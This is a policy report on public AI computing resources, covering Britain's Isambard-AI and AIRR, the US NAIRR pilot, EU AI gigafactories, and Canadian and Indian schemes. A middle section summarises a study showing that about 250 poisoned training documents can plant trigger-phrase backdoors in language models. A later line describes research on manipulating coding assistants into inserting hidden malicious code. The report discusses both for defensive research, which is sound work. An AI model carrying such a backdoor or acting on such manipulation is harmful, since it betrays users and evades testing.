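AIRR's capacity is due to rise from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 in 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. This is close to the 1.9-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured for the world's leading public machines before 2025. Emberson estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. If that pace continued for five years, world capacity would grow about 390-fold, and AIRR's share of it would fall to about a twentieth of its 2025 level, even if AIRR met its target.

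The target also depends on how DSIT counts exaflops. Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops is an 8-bit figure that assumes sparsity. DSIT's explanation of "AI exaflop" doesn't specify a number format, and newer chips have much higher ratings in 4-bit arithmetic. Part of the twentyfold increase could therefore come from counting 4-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones, and faster 4-bit arithmetic would help with running models more than with training them.

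In June 2026, DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) announced the largest planned addition, a £750 million AIRR supercomputer that mixes several kinds of chip. DSIT set aside £400 million for specialised chips, most of them for inference. It planned to award £150 million of that in summer 2026 as an early order for new designs, to give young companies a first customer. The remaining £350 million is for established suppliers' hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure.

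DSIT did not yet have a site for the machine. Its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice updated in July, asked British research organisations interested in hosting it to respond by 10 August. The first phase, of up to 10 megawatts, is due to open in early 2028, and the full service, of 20 to 30 megawatts, in the financial year 2029–30. The host will run the building, and DSIT will decide who may use the computer. The host has until December 2028 to obtain the required security certificates, months after the first phase is due to open. Anyone planning sensitive work on that phase will need to know whether the host already has the certificates.

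By December 2026, Zenith was the only supercomputer AIRR had gained since its launch. In a year, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. However, Salmon's source for these positions ranks machines by 64-bit speed, which is a poor measure of how well they handle AI work. Most of the promised increase was still more than a year away.

### Who gets time

Access to AIRR is free. DSIT's roadmap criticises Britain's earlier allocation of public computing as slow and fragmented, and more concerned with keeping machines busy than with what they produced. It promises to favour large, ambitious projects under the slogan "Inclusivity, but not equality", and divides AIRR's capacity into three tracks:

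- General use is for universities, companies and public bodies with shorter projects, and has a simpler application.
- Mission-driven research covers government priorities such as fusion, new materials, medicine and engineering biology. Researchers answer themed calls and usually receive time for longer.
- AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, have dedicated access. Each decides how to use or share out its own time.

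Officials opened the application routes in stages. The update history of the government's guidance page, *AI Research Resource* (2025), lists an "Innovator" route in November 2025 and an open call in June 2026. AIRR's intended users include academic researchers and small and medium-sized firms. The open call used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. The funder does not need to find a separate panel, but applicants have to judge their competitors. The open call closed on 17 July, the day a separate call for cloud computing appeared. DSIT wants rented capacity for inference and for sudden peaks in demand.

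The Sovereign AI Unit works more like an investor. It has up to £500 million, began backing companies in April 2026, and can award each start-up as many as 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. The capacity formula shows how much of the machine that takes, assuming that users keep the chips busy 80 per cent of the time:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 38.2 million GPU-hours a year

1 million ÷ 38.2 million ≈ 2.6 per cent

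A full award therefore provides as much computing time as the entire machine running for more than nine days, or 114 chips running continuously for a year. An academic with four GPUs would need 28 years to use as much. The award is about a sixth of the computing time used to train Apertus, so a start-up could build a substantial model with it but would struggle to compete with the largest developers.

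The University of Bristol names six start-ups in the first round of computing awards, including Prima Mente, which builds biological models for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Cosine, which makes a coding assistant. If all six received the maximum award, they would use about 16 per cent of Isambard-AI's annual computing time. The unit chooses these companies itself, so their awards do not go through the open call's peer review.

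AISI's guaranteed time is for testing models, trying to break their safeguards and studying the risks of the most advanced systems. DSIT argues that AISI needs a separate track because it has to work independently and at short notice. If AISI had to compete for computing time before each test, it could hardly work this way while a company waited to release a model.

### The data-poisoning study

The best-known safety research connected with Isambard-AI is a study of how attackers might corrupt a model's training data. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a user's message contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because testers don't know the phrase.

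*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison the model. If this were true, large models would be safer because they train on more text. The team came mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

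They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each contained a snippet of ordinary writing, then the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

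The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the text, as previously assumed, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

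In another experiment, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the total training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

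These results make the first step of an attack look easy, but they do not show that an attacker could compromise a commercial chatbot. Anthropic notes that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes. Further training on clean text weakened the Pythia backdoor. Training meant to imitate a developer's safety work nearly eliminated it, and 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a similar backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some earlier research suggests that larger models might retain backdoors better, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial system.

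How much of this study ran on Isambard-AI is less clear than official accounts imply. Hazell (2026) reports in *UK Sovereign AI* that Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, gave the study as an example of AISI's work on the machine. Souly and colleagues thank its operators but don't identify which experiments used it. They credit the Pythia runs to Baskerville, a smaller supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, and they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. Javier Rando, who was affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich, conducted the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic researchers, so those models may have been trained on Anthropic's computers. By elimination, the Llama experiments are the most likely to have used Isambard-AI. The study is therefore weak evidence of what Isambard-AI made possible, though it is good evidence of what AISI can do with partners and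 several computers.

Isambard-AI could have run the main experiment easily. Training the 72 models took about 2.5 × 10²³ calculations, assuming six per parameter per token, and the largest size accounted for nearly three-quarters of them. At the speed the Apertus team achieved on the same type of chip, that is about 230,000 GPU-hours, which is 0.6 per cent of Isambard-AI's annual capacity and less than a quarter of the maximum award to one start-up. Important safety research can therefore run on a national machine without displacing much other work, provided that somebody reserves time for it.

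### Delay, reversals and scale

Critics of the British programme have good grounds to complain about delay. The 2023 review recommended opening an AI resource that summer, but the full service arrived two years later. When ministers announced the £750 million mixed-chip machine, The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* pointed out that it was four years away. DSIT's phased plan partly answers this complaint, since the first 10 megawatts should arrive in early 2028. Buying later also gets better chips for the same money, but neither advantage will help researchers who need computing time in 2027.

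In its roadmap, DSIT concedes that public computing has suffered from funding that stops abruptly, and promises multi-year budgets and regular replacement of machines. That promise is hard to rely on so far. The £2 billion is a maximum, and DSIT expects annual spending to pass £300 million only in 2029, by which time a general election will be due. DSIT is also seeking a host for the new machine without committing to make an award. This is normal in procurement, but Edinburgh has already had a machine announced and withdrawn.

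The argument about scale is partly about the purpose of public machines. Sherman (2026) argues in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* that Britain needs computing under its own control, and that partnerships with AI companies will not be enough to build competitive firms. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, makes a similar case, citing Anthropic's withdrawal of its two most powerful models from all customers worldwide in June 2026, after an American order barred foreign nationals from using them. British companies that had started to build on one of the models lost access overnight.

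Ministers reply that Britain does not need to own everything. At London Tech Week that month, Narayan defined sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices, and DSIT expects private data centres to supply the vast majority of the country's computing. Isambard-AI would not have replaced the withdrawn models, because companies would still have needed a trained model of the same quality. British companies can use the computer to train or run alternatives, as Cosine is trying to do with a coding model. This independence is limited, however, because NVIDIA supplies Isambard-AI's chips. In October 2026 NVIDIA also donated computing power for AI research in Britain (Meese, 2026, *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*).

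The government's best evidence is the London Economics evaluation, which counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two-fifths of AIRR's users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. But users have a reason to speak well of free computing, and an "innovation" can be anything from a drug candidate to a small program. A companion study estimates a return of £6 for each £1 of public spending. That figure covers Britain's investment in AI computing more broadly, so it does not show whether Isambard-AI or Dawn was worth its cost.

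Forecasts of demand also require caution. Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, estimates that British users currently need 33 billion to 40 billion GPU-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also finds that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of current demand for advanced computing. The two figures can't be measuring the same thing, because Isambard-AI, running every hour of the year, would supply 48 million GPU-hours, less than 0.15 per cent of the lower estimate. Technopolis acknowledges that its survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines, which may explain the 15 per cent figure.

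London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period it studied, but that the Sovereign AI awards and other new allocations were beginning to strain the system by the end of its work. Until the next large machine opens in 2028, any hours that DSIT guarantees to start-ups or AISI will be unavailable to researchers in the open calls.

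## The US research resource, from pilot to permanent programme, 2024 to 2026

While Britain was building Isambard-AI, NSF opened the NAIRR pilot, a national service with no supercomputer of its own. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data, software and access to models, and researchers apply for all of it through one website. Officials, academics and companies met in early November 2023 to start designing the pilot, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024), and NSF opened it less than three months later.

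### What agencies and companies contributed

NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside organisations, including companies and charities, as partners. The Department of Energy offered time on the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge and on test machines with unusual AI chips. Agencies including NASA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied datasets.

NVIDIA pledged $30 million of support, including $24 million of time on DGX Cloud, its rented computing service. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together they account for $50 million of the roughly $57 million in gifts with a dollar value on NSF's list. Other donors gave computing hours (one supplier offered a million GPU-hours), software licences or staff time. In 2025 UIDP, an association that promotes partnerships between universities and companies, put NSF's own investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind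 contributions at $80 million a year. The $80 million probably overstates what the government would have spent on the same computing, because cloud credits are worth their face value only to someone who would have paid full price.

Most of the public computing comes from university machines that NSF already supported. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the chips in each. Five university centres have 1,360 NVIDIA H100s and GH200s between them, both built around the same accelerator: 608 at Texas, 456 at Illinois, 136 at San Diego, and 80 each at Pittsburgh and Purdue. The total is a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI, and NSF also awards time on some of these machines through ACCESS, its ordinary allocation scheme. Even with every chip in the Texas cluster, training a model like Switzerland's Apertus would take more than 13 months. The pilot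 is therefore much better suited to hundreds of modest projects than to one large one.

For the pilot, NSF paid for 208 NVIDIA GH200 chips and 64 H200s to enlarge two machines at Illinois, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. The enlarged machines give pilot projects the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on an A100, an older and slower NVIDIA chip.

### From a three-page proposal to a machine

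A researcher applies with a proposal of at most three pages. The project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work for an eligible organisation and be based in the United States, though only a few resources require citizenship. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to write a request for computing, not a grant proposal. About a page covers the scientific goal. Another covers how much computing and storage the project needs and how the applicant calculated this, preferably from trial runs. The rest describes the team and any help it needs.

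At least two reviewers read each proposal. They judge whether the project fits the pilot's priorities, whether the method is feasible and whether the team could start at once. They also check that the project needs the pilot's resources and that its estimate of computing time is justified. The reviewers are volunteers, according to the portal's *Current Opportunities* page.

A matching committee then assigns the selected projects to machines. Every organisation that contributes a resource, including the companies, has a representative on the committee. It may reduce a request or offer a different machine. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies.

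Proposals submitted by the 15th of a month usually get a decision by the end of the following month, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though Dahan and colleagues say it can take up to three months. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Researchers then have 12 months to use the award, up from six in the NAIRR Pilot's first *Call Instructions*. They must report on their progress and make their research products openly available.

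The pilot makes other kinds of award besides these research allocations. Classroom awards support university courses and short training programmes. Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class of 150 students who spend most of the term on ordinary processors and then use half an A100 or more for a final project:

150 students × 2 weeks × 10 hours a week = 3,000 GPU-hours

That is about a third of what one chip supplies in a year, so a programme can teach many students with very few accelerators.

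Start-up awards, named for starting a project rather than a company, give researchers a trial period to get their software working and measure how much time a full project would need. They last up to three months on a single resource, and reviewers answer applications within two weeks. The awards help applicants without their own cluster, who would otherwise struggle to produce the trial runs that reviewers look for.

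A fourth kind of award, called a deep partnership, lets researchers work closely with a supplier's staff. OpenMined's *Two Years In* argues that "simply listing resources on a portal is not enough" and that researchers need training and continuing support. OpenMined makes privacy software and takes part in these partnerships, so it has an interest in promoting them. But the Apertus engineers also found that large machines are hard to use without expert help.

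### What the pilot delivered

NSF's counts have risen steadily:

| Date | Reach of the pilot |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects in 42 states, from over 600 requests |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states |
| Early 2026 | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in all 50 states |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects |

The April 2025 figures come from *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025), a talk by the director of the NSF office that runs NAIRR. The student count is from NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, and the latest count is from NSF's announcement of the NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's total of about 900 for the first two and a half years includes educators as well as research teams.

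Demand exceeded supply. By April 2025 the pilot had received about 1.7 requests for every project it approved, although some may still have been under review. OpenMined's *One Year In* mentions requests for 100 million GPU-hours, about twice what Isambard-AI could supply by running non-stop for a year. That total is a weak measure of need because the computing is free and the pilot sets no upper limit on requests. Antypas also reported that researchers were using 80 per cent of the partners' resources. If the other fifth went unused while projects were waiting, some of what the partners offered was not what researchers wanted.

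All the figures in the table measure use. A project is counted when it receives an award, whether or not it later leads to a discovery. When NSF invited bids to run the Operations Center, it classed users, students served and geographic reach as "activity metrics", and patents, discoveries, new companies, jobs and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR as measures of outcome and impact. Even the outcome and impact measures would show the pilot's benefit only if compared with what the same researchers would have done without it. NSF says that many teams could hardly have done their work without the pilot. This is plausible, since a typical academic can use about four GPUs, but NSF offers no comparison group.

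At Cornell, a start-up award from the pilot supported KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI models look at images of ropes and try to tie or untie them. The researchers trained and tested several kinds of model and reported at the NeurIPS conference that they managed simple untying but did worse as the knots became more complex. The pilot also supported a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal. The team found that the assistants were vulnerable to this attack.

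Both projects produced findings that other researchers can check. Two others that NSF highlights are further from a result. One is training a model to recognise farm pests from more than 134 million images paired with descriptions. The other is developing a model to plan internal radiotherapy for cervical cancer, which could make planning faster and more consistent between clinics. NSF says these models can benefit farmers and patients, but reports no trial in which they have.

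### The NAIRR Operations Center

NSF planned the pilot as a two-year trial. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it running and on 1 September 2026 announced the NAIRR Operations Center, which will turn it into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and NSF is paying $35 million over five years, as Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*.

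The Operations Center will run a new national portal, train and support users, and work with the agencies and companies that contribute resources. It will also link NAIRR to NSF's programmes for scientific data and to planned regional hubs, where states, universities and companies would share machines and teach people to use them. NSF requires it to set up a forum where users elect a chair and board independently of the centre's managers.

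Under NSF's call for bids, the award does not pay for research or for buying or operating the computers on which researchers run their projects. The Operations Center also may not hold the competitions that decide which resources NSF funds. San Diego and Texas both run machines that the pilot allocates, so without this restriction they would be judging their own bids against their rivals'.

The Operations Center must give NSF a detailed plan after three months and a plan for measuring outcomes after six. Within a year, the new portal should replace the pilot's, and the centre must propose how it will handle allocations and user support. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. If NSF counts from the September announcement, the plan for measuring outcomes is due around March 2027, more than three years after the pilot began. Researchers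 who received early awards will have finished their projects by then, and it will be harder to find out what difference the computing made to them.

### The money and the 2023 plan

In 2023 the NAIRR Task Force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Congress provided $30 million in the 2026 budget, according to the University of Colorado's summary of the law. That is 7 per cent of the plan's yearly average. Senate appropriators had proposed the same sum and House appropriators $25 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* and *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (both 2025). President Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Adding UIDP's $80 million of yearly donations would bring the total to about a quarter of the plan's yearly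 average.

The whole office that runs NAIRR spent $249 million in 2025, according to NSF (2026). Reports that NAIRR's funding would rise by $400 million in 2026 do not fit these figures, because such an increase would have more than doubled the office's budget. NSF's total discretionary budget fell slightly in 2026, from $8.83 billion to $8.75 billion, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

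The $30 million understates what American academics can use, because NSF pays for large machines from other accounts. Its Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas centre leads, will cost about $457 million. In 2025 Antypas expected it to open in the 2027 financial year, which ends next September, and to be the largest supercomputer at any academic institution. NAIRR's users will be able to use it. NSF has also committed $75 million, two and a half times NAIRR's 2026 budget, to a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, and NVIDIA is contributing another $77 million, according to an NSF bulletin.

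NAIRR's prospects for 2027 are uncertain. In its budget request, NSF supports taking NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", but the chapter on AI gives no figure for it. The request would cut NSF's spending on AI from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, and the budget of the computing directorate, which includes NAIRR's office, by 63 per cent. Congress may well refuse these cuts, since for 2026 it gave NSF more than twice what the administration requested. But House appropriators also want to cut NSF's total budget to $7 billion, 20 per cent less than in 2026, according to the newsletter *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward with Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*.

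### The bill to put NAIRR into law

NAIRR's supporters have been trying to establish it in law since before the Operations Center existed. The pilot carried out an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked, but NSF told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running. The programme therefore depends on support from NSF and the White House and on annual funding from Congress, any of which could be withdrawn.

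The CREATE AI Act would require NSF to establish NAIRR. The House Science Committee approved an early version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in the next Congress as H.R. 2385. The committee approved it again in June 2026, 29 to 0, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together technically. The Senate version, S. 4441, was introduced and sent to committee on 29 April 2026, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). It would give NSF a year to establish NAIRR, and PolicyRisk notes that it would require an annual public progress report.

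Neither bill appears to have advanced since. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation in the next one. The obstacle is hard to identify, because the legislation has sponsors from both parties, support from trade associations and no recorded opposition in the House committee. Passing it would make NAIRR harder to close but would not set its budget, since Congress decides each year how much to appropriate.

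### Whether donors shape the research

Some donors chose the research subject as well as the size of their gift. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. These subjects are worthwhile, but a panel of scientists with $1 million to award might have chosen others. Intel and NVIDIA also train researchers to use their products, which gives those researchers a reason to keep buying them.

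Companies sit on the matching committee, so they can see proposals from anyone who asks for their resources. This could discourage researchers who plan to look for faults in a supplier's model. The pilot's rules create that risk but do not show that a company has ever turned down an awkward project. Researchers can avoid the risk by using only public machines, but those do not offer the company models they would want to study.

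Donated resources can also run out, so a student cannot plan a five-year doctorate around them. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page warns applicants that resources may leave the pilot once projects have used up a donor's contribution. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google's cloud as "on pause". DGX Cloud had accounted for $24 million of the original pledges.

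The main argument for accepting donations is speed. NSF opened a service within three months of the first design meeting, without the $2.6 billion, whereas Isambard-AI took 21 months from contract award to official launch. Antypas also concluded in a review of the first year that the partnership offered far more variety than public resources alone could have. Researchers could try specialised chips from Cerebras and Groq, as well as commercial models whose weights no government owns.

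The donors' influence was also limited, because more projects used public resources than private ones. By the end of March 2025, agencies had supported 266 projects and industry 172, including some supported by both. But the largest computing awards involved industry and the Department of Energy. Researchers who need the most computing and have the fewest alternatives therefore depend most on donors, and the Operations Center has no money to buy computing for them. The Leadership-Class facility should help once it opens, if NSF reserves enough of its computing time for AI.

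## Public AI computing in the European Union, Canada and Asia

Britain bought its main AI machines outright, and the United States built NAIRR from university computers and donations. Other governments have divided ownership and cost differently. The European Union shares the cost of supercomputers with its member states and now wants companies to build much larger sites. Canada divides its money between a public machine, private data centres and firms' computing bills. India subsidises time on privately owned chips. Japan and South Korea buy machines and chips for the state, and China is trying to link the regional centres it has already built.

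### EuroHPC, JUPITER and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a legal body whose members are the EU, participating states and private associations. It lets countries share machines that few of them would buy alone. A national centre offers to host a supercomputer, EuroHPC and the host country split the price, and each gets computing time in proportion to what it paid. EuroHPC awards the EU's share to users across Europe through open calls.

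Its largest machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany. It cost about €500 million, half from EuroHPC and half from the German federal and state governments. It opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. If a training job used every chip with no loss of efficiency, JUPITER could supply the 6 million GPU-hours used for Switzerland's Apertus in about ten days.

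JUPITER ranked fifth in the world by 64-bit speed in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, is due to arrive in France in 2027, according to the same announcement. In July 2026, however, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) had already counted Alice Recoque among 12 "deployed" supercomputers.

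In 2024 the EU extended EuroHPC's work to AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help companies use it. The European Parliament backed the change by 525 votes to 32. There are now 19 AI Factories at various stages of construction, plus 13 "antennas", smaller centres that connect local users to a factory elsewhere. Start-ups and other small firms get the support free. Companies as well as academics can use most of these machines, but mainly for publicly funded research, public services and innovation by smaller firms.

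### Gigafactories

The most advanced AI Factories will have up to about 25,000 accelerators, which the EU considers enough mainly for middle-range models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) therefore created a larger category, the AI gigafactory, with at least three to four times as many accelerators. The call for bids covers four sites with at least 75,000 accelerators each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). A site with 100,000 accelerators would have half as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, although its chips should be faster.

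Companies will own and run most of each gigafactory. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match its share. A consortium of companies and other partners pays the rest, along with all the running costs. For a hypothetical site with €3 billion of equipment, the maximum EU payment and an equal national payment would be:

0.17 × €3 billion = €510 million each

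The consortium would have to find the other €1.98 billion, plus the cost of the building, which the public share does not cover.

In return, the EU and the states receive computing time for at least five years, in proportion to their payments. At the maximum rate, the EU's share of seven minimum-size sites would equal about 102,000 chips, and the states' matching share would be the same size. Each share would be several times the size of JUPITER.

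EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written for national governments, describes two forms the public money can take, and bidders choose between them. In the first, the EU and the state help pay for the equipment at the start. In the second, they promise to buy computing time and spread the payments over about five years, with an allowance for the consortium's financing costs. At an assumed 8 per cent a year, five annual payments equivalent to €510 million today would come to about €128 million each, or €639 million altogether. The total is higher under the second form, but less public money is at risk if the site opens late or never opens.

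The voting rules give the Commission a veto and larger states more weight. To approve a call, select a consortium or set the terms of access, EuroHPC's governing board needs the agreement of the EU and of at least 55 per cent of the participating member states, together representing 65 per cent of the participating states' population. Before the board selects a consortium, independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids. National governments have no role in that assessment, because EuroHPC does not want a selection to count as a decision by the state that pays for it. Once a site exists, each state's voting power on its supervisory body depends on how much that state has contributed.

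That supervisory body must approve any change of ownership, any major change of purpose, and any access deal with a foreign organisation that might threaten EU interests. The consortium's lead organisation must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. These rules go further than owning a share of the computing time, because they limit what the private owner can do with the rest of the site.

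The EU's portion is free for public bodies, for research funded by certain EU programmes, and for innovation by small and growing companies. EuroHPC may also hold competitions that award free computing time to develop open frontier models, which the winners must make widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Larger companies would normally buy time from the consortium.

### Progress and money to December 2026

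EuroHPC opened bidding on 30 July 2026, after planning to do so in February or later. The original deadline of 12 November was moved to 3 December for one part of the call and 4 February 2027 for the other because some governments had not finished their national budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). In July, EuroHPC still expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites to be operating within 18 months. On that schedule, the first would open in the second half of 2028.

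The plan is for €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, DW (2026) reported. Open Future puts the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The rest of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. If the EU paid the maximum 17 per cent of the cost of computing equipment, €1 billion would support about €5.9 billion of equipment. The EU could support more by paying a smaller percentage, but companies would then carry more of the risk.

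Supporters expect a guaranteed public customer to make investors more willing to pay for the remaining capacity. However, the government's purchase covers at most about a third of the equipment, and the consortium must find customers for the rest. Eighteen member states had signed up to the joint purchase, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. This suggests that governments want the capacity, but it is weaker evidence that businesses will pay for it.

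Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, points out that the gigafactories also leave Europe dependent on American chips. EuroHPC may negotiate joint contracts for processors that every consortium can use. That could improve price and delivery terms, though American export rules would still apply.

### What Europe's auditors found

The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) found EuroHPC's accounts in order but was more critical of how it spent money and worked with industry. EuroHPC committed only 22 per cent of its 2024 budget for investments under Digital Europe, the EU programme that funds much of this equipment, compared with 89 per cent in 2023. It cancelled or postponed other investments to pay for the first seven AI Factories, which it awarded about €765 million in December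 2024, so the low rate partly reflects a change of priorities.

Under the programmes that began in 2021, private members were supposed to contribute €900 million, but they had contributed only €2.8 million by the end of 2024. The auditors attributed the shortfall to EuroHPC's own rules. Private members could not contribute to buying supercomputers or setting up AI Factories, which made up some 70 per cent of EuroHPC's activities. They could contribute only through innovation grants, which made up about 3 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent, or less than 1 per cent of all activities.

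EuroHPC had not filled 14 of the 39 posts that it should have filled by the end of 2023. Its staff of 40 was responsible for a programme worth around €7 billion. Its cash surplus grew to €904.7 million, and it estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million because of a supplier's financial difficulties.

EuroHPC attributed some of its slow grant payments to delays in checking recipients' reports. In response to earlier audits, it tested a disaster recovery plan, adopted controls for sensitive jobs and improved how it screened job applicants. The auditors closed those three points but kept five others open, including those on vacancies, the cash surplus and private contributions. In 2026 the European Parliament again criticised EuroHPC's recruitment, budget execution and lack of private money (*Discharge 2024*).

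The gigafactories give companies a much more direct way to invest, which may ease the problem with private money. They also add seven large contracts to the work of an organisation that was struggling to fill its posts. In May 2024 the auditors criticised EU spending on AI more broadly, finding poor coordination and monitoring and no properly targeted investment goal, as Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy* reported. The gigafactory plan has numerical targets for sites and chips, but these measure capacity rather than what users achieve with it.

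### Canada's three-way split

Canada announced C$2 billion for AI computing in its 2024 budget, to be spent over five years, according to OECD.AI's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). The government divided it as follows:

- Up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers.
- Up to C$700 million for the AI Compute Challenge, which supports commercial data centres.
- Up to C$300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing.

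The public supercomputer is the slowest part of Canada's AI computing plans. The government invited proposals for it in April 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026) and will pay up to C$890 million over seven financial years, beginning in 2026–27. Universities, colleges and non-profit organisations can apply, alone or at the head of a consortium. They must keep data in Canada. Canadians must own the core equipment or control it by contract, and must decide who may use it (Digital Policy Alert, *ISED closes call for applications*). Applications have closed, but researchers cannot yet use the machine.

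In its *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, the industry department (ISED) says the government wants private data centre proposals that add commercial capacity at affordable prices and help Canadian AI companies grow. An early award of up to C$240 million went to Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, which planned to use a new Canadian data centre run by the American company CoreWeave. This arrangement keeps the computers in Canada, but a foreign company operates them, so it provides weaker control than the government requires for its public machine.

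The Access Fund has moved fastest because its recipients can rent chips that already exist. In May 2026 it awarded C$66 million to 44 companies, an average of C$1.5 million each, according to Refdesk's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies* (2026). The companies' aims include detecting wildfires earlier, discovering drugs and improving public transport (Government of Canada, 2026), but it is too early to judge the results. The minister responsible called the fund oversubscribed. This is better evidence of need than requests for free computing time, because applicants must pay part of the cost.

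In June 2026 the Canadian government promised another C$700 million for smaller firms' computing in its new AI strategy. HTN's *National AI strategy for Canada announces billions in investment* (2026) describes this as a new fund, while The Logic reports that it will go into the existing one. Either way, support for users rises from 15 per cent of the original C$2 billion to about 37 per cent of the enlarged total, the same share as public supercomputers. That should help companies soon, but Canada will get less lasting benefit if they spend the money with foreign cloud suppliers and the subsidy later ends.

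### India's subsidised GPU-hours

India chose to use private machines from the start. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years, about 44 per cent of it for computing. The government invites cloud companies to offer accelerators at an hourly price. Other suppliers must match the lowest acceptable bid for each type of chip to take part. Approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies order time through a government website, and the state pays up to 40 per cent of the bill.

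In the first round, in January 2025, ten companies offered 18,693 accelerators at an average of about ₹116 an hour. With the full subsidy, the user would pay:

₹116 × 0.6 ≈ ₹70 an hour

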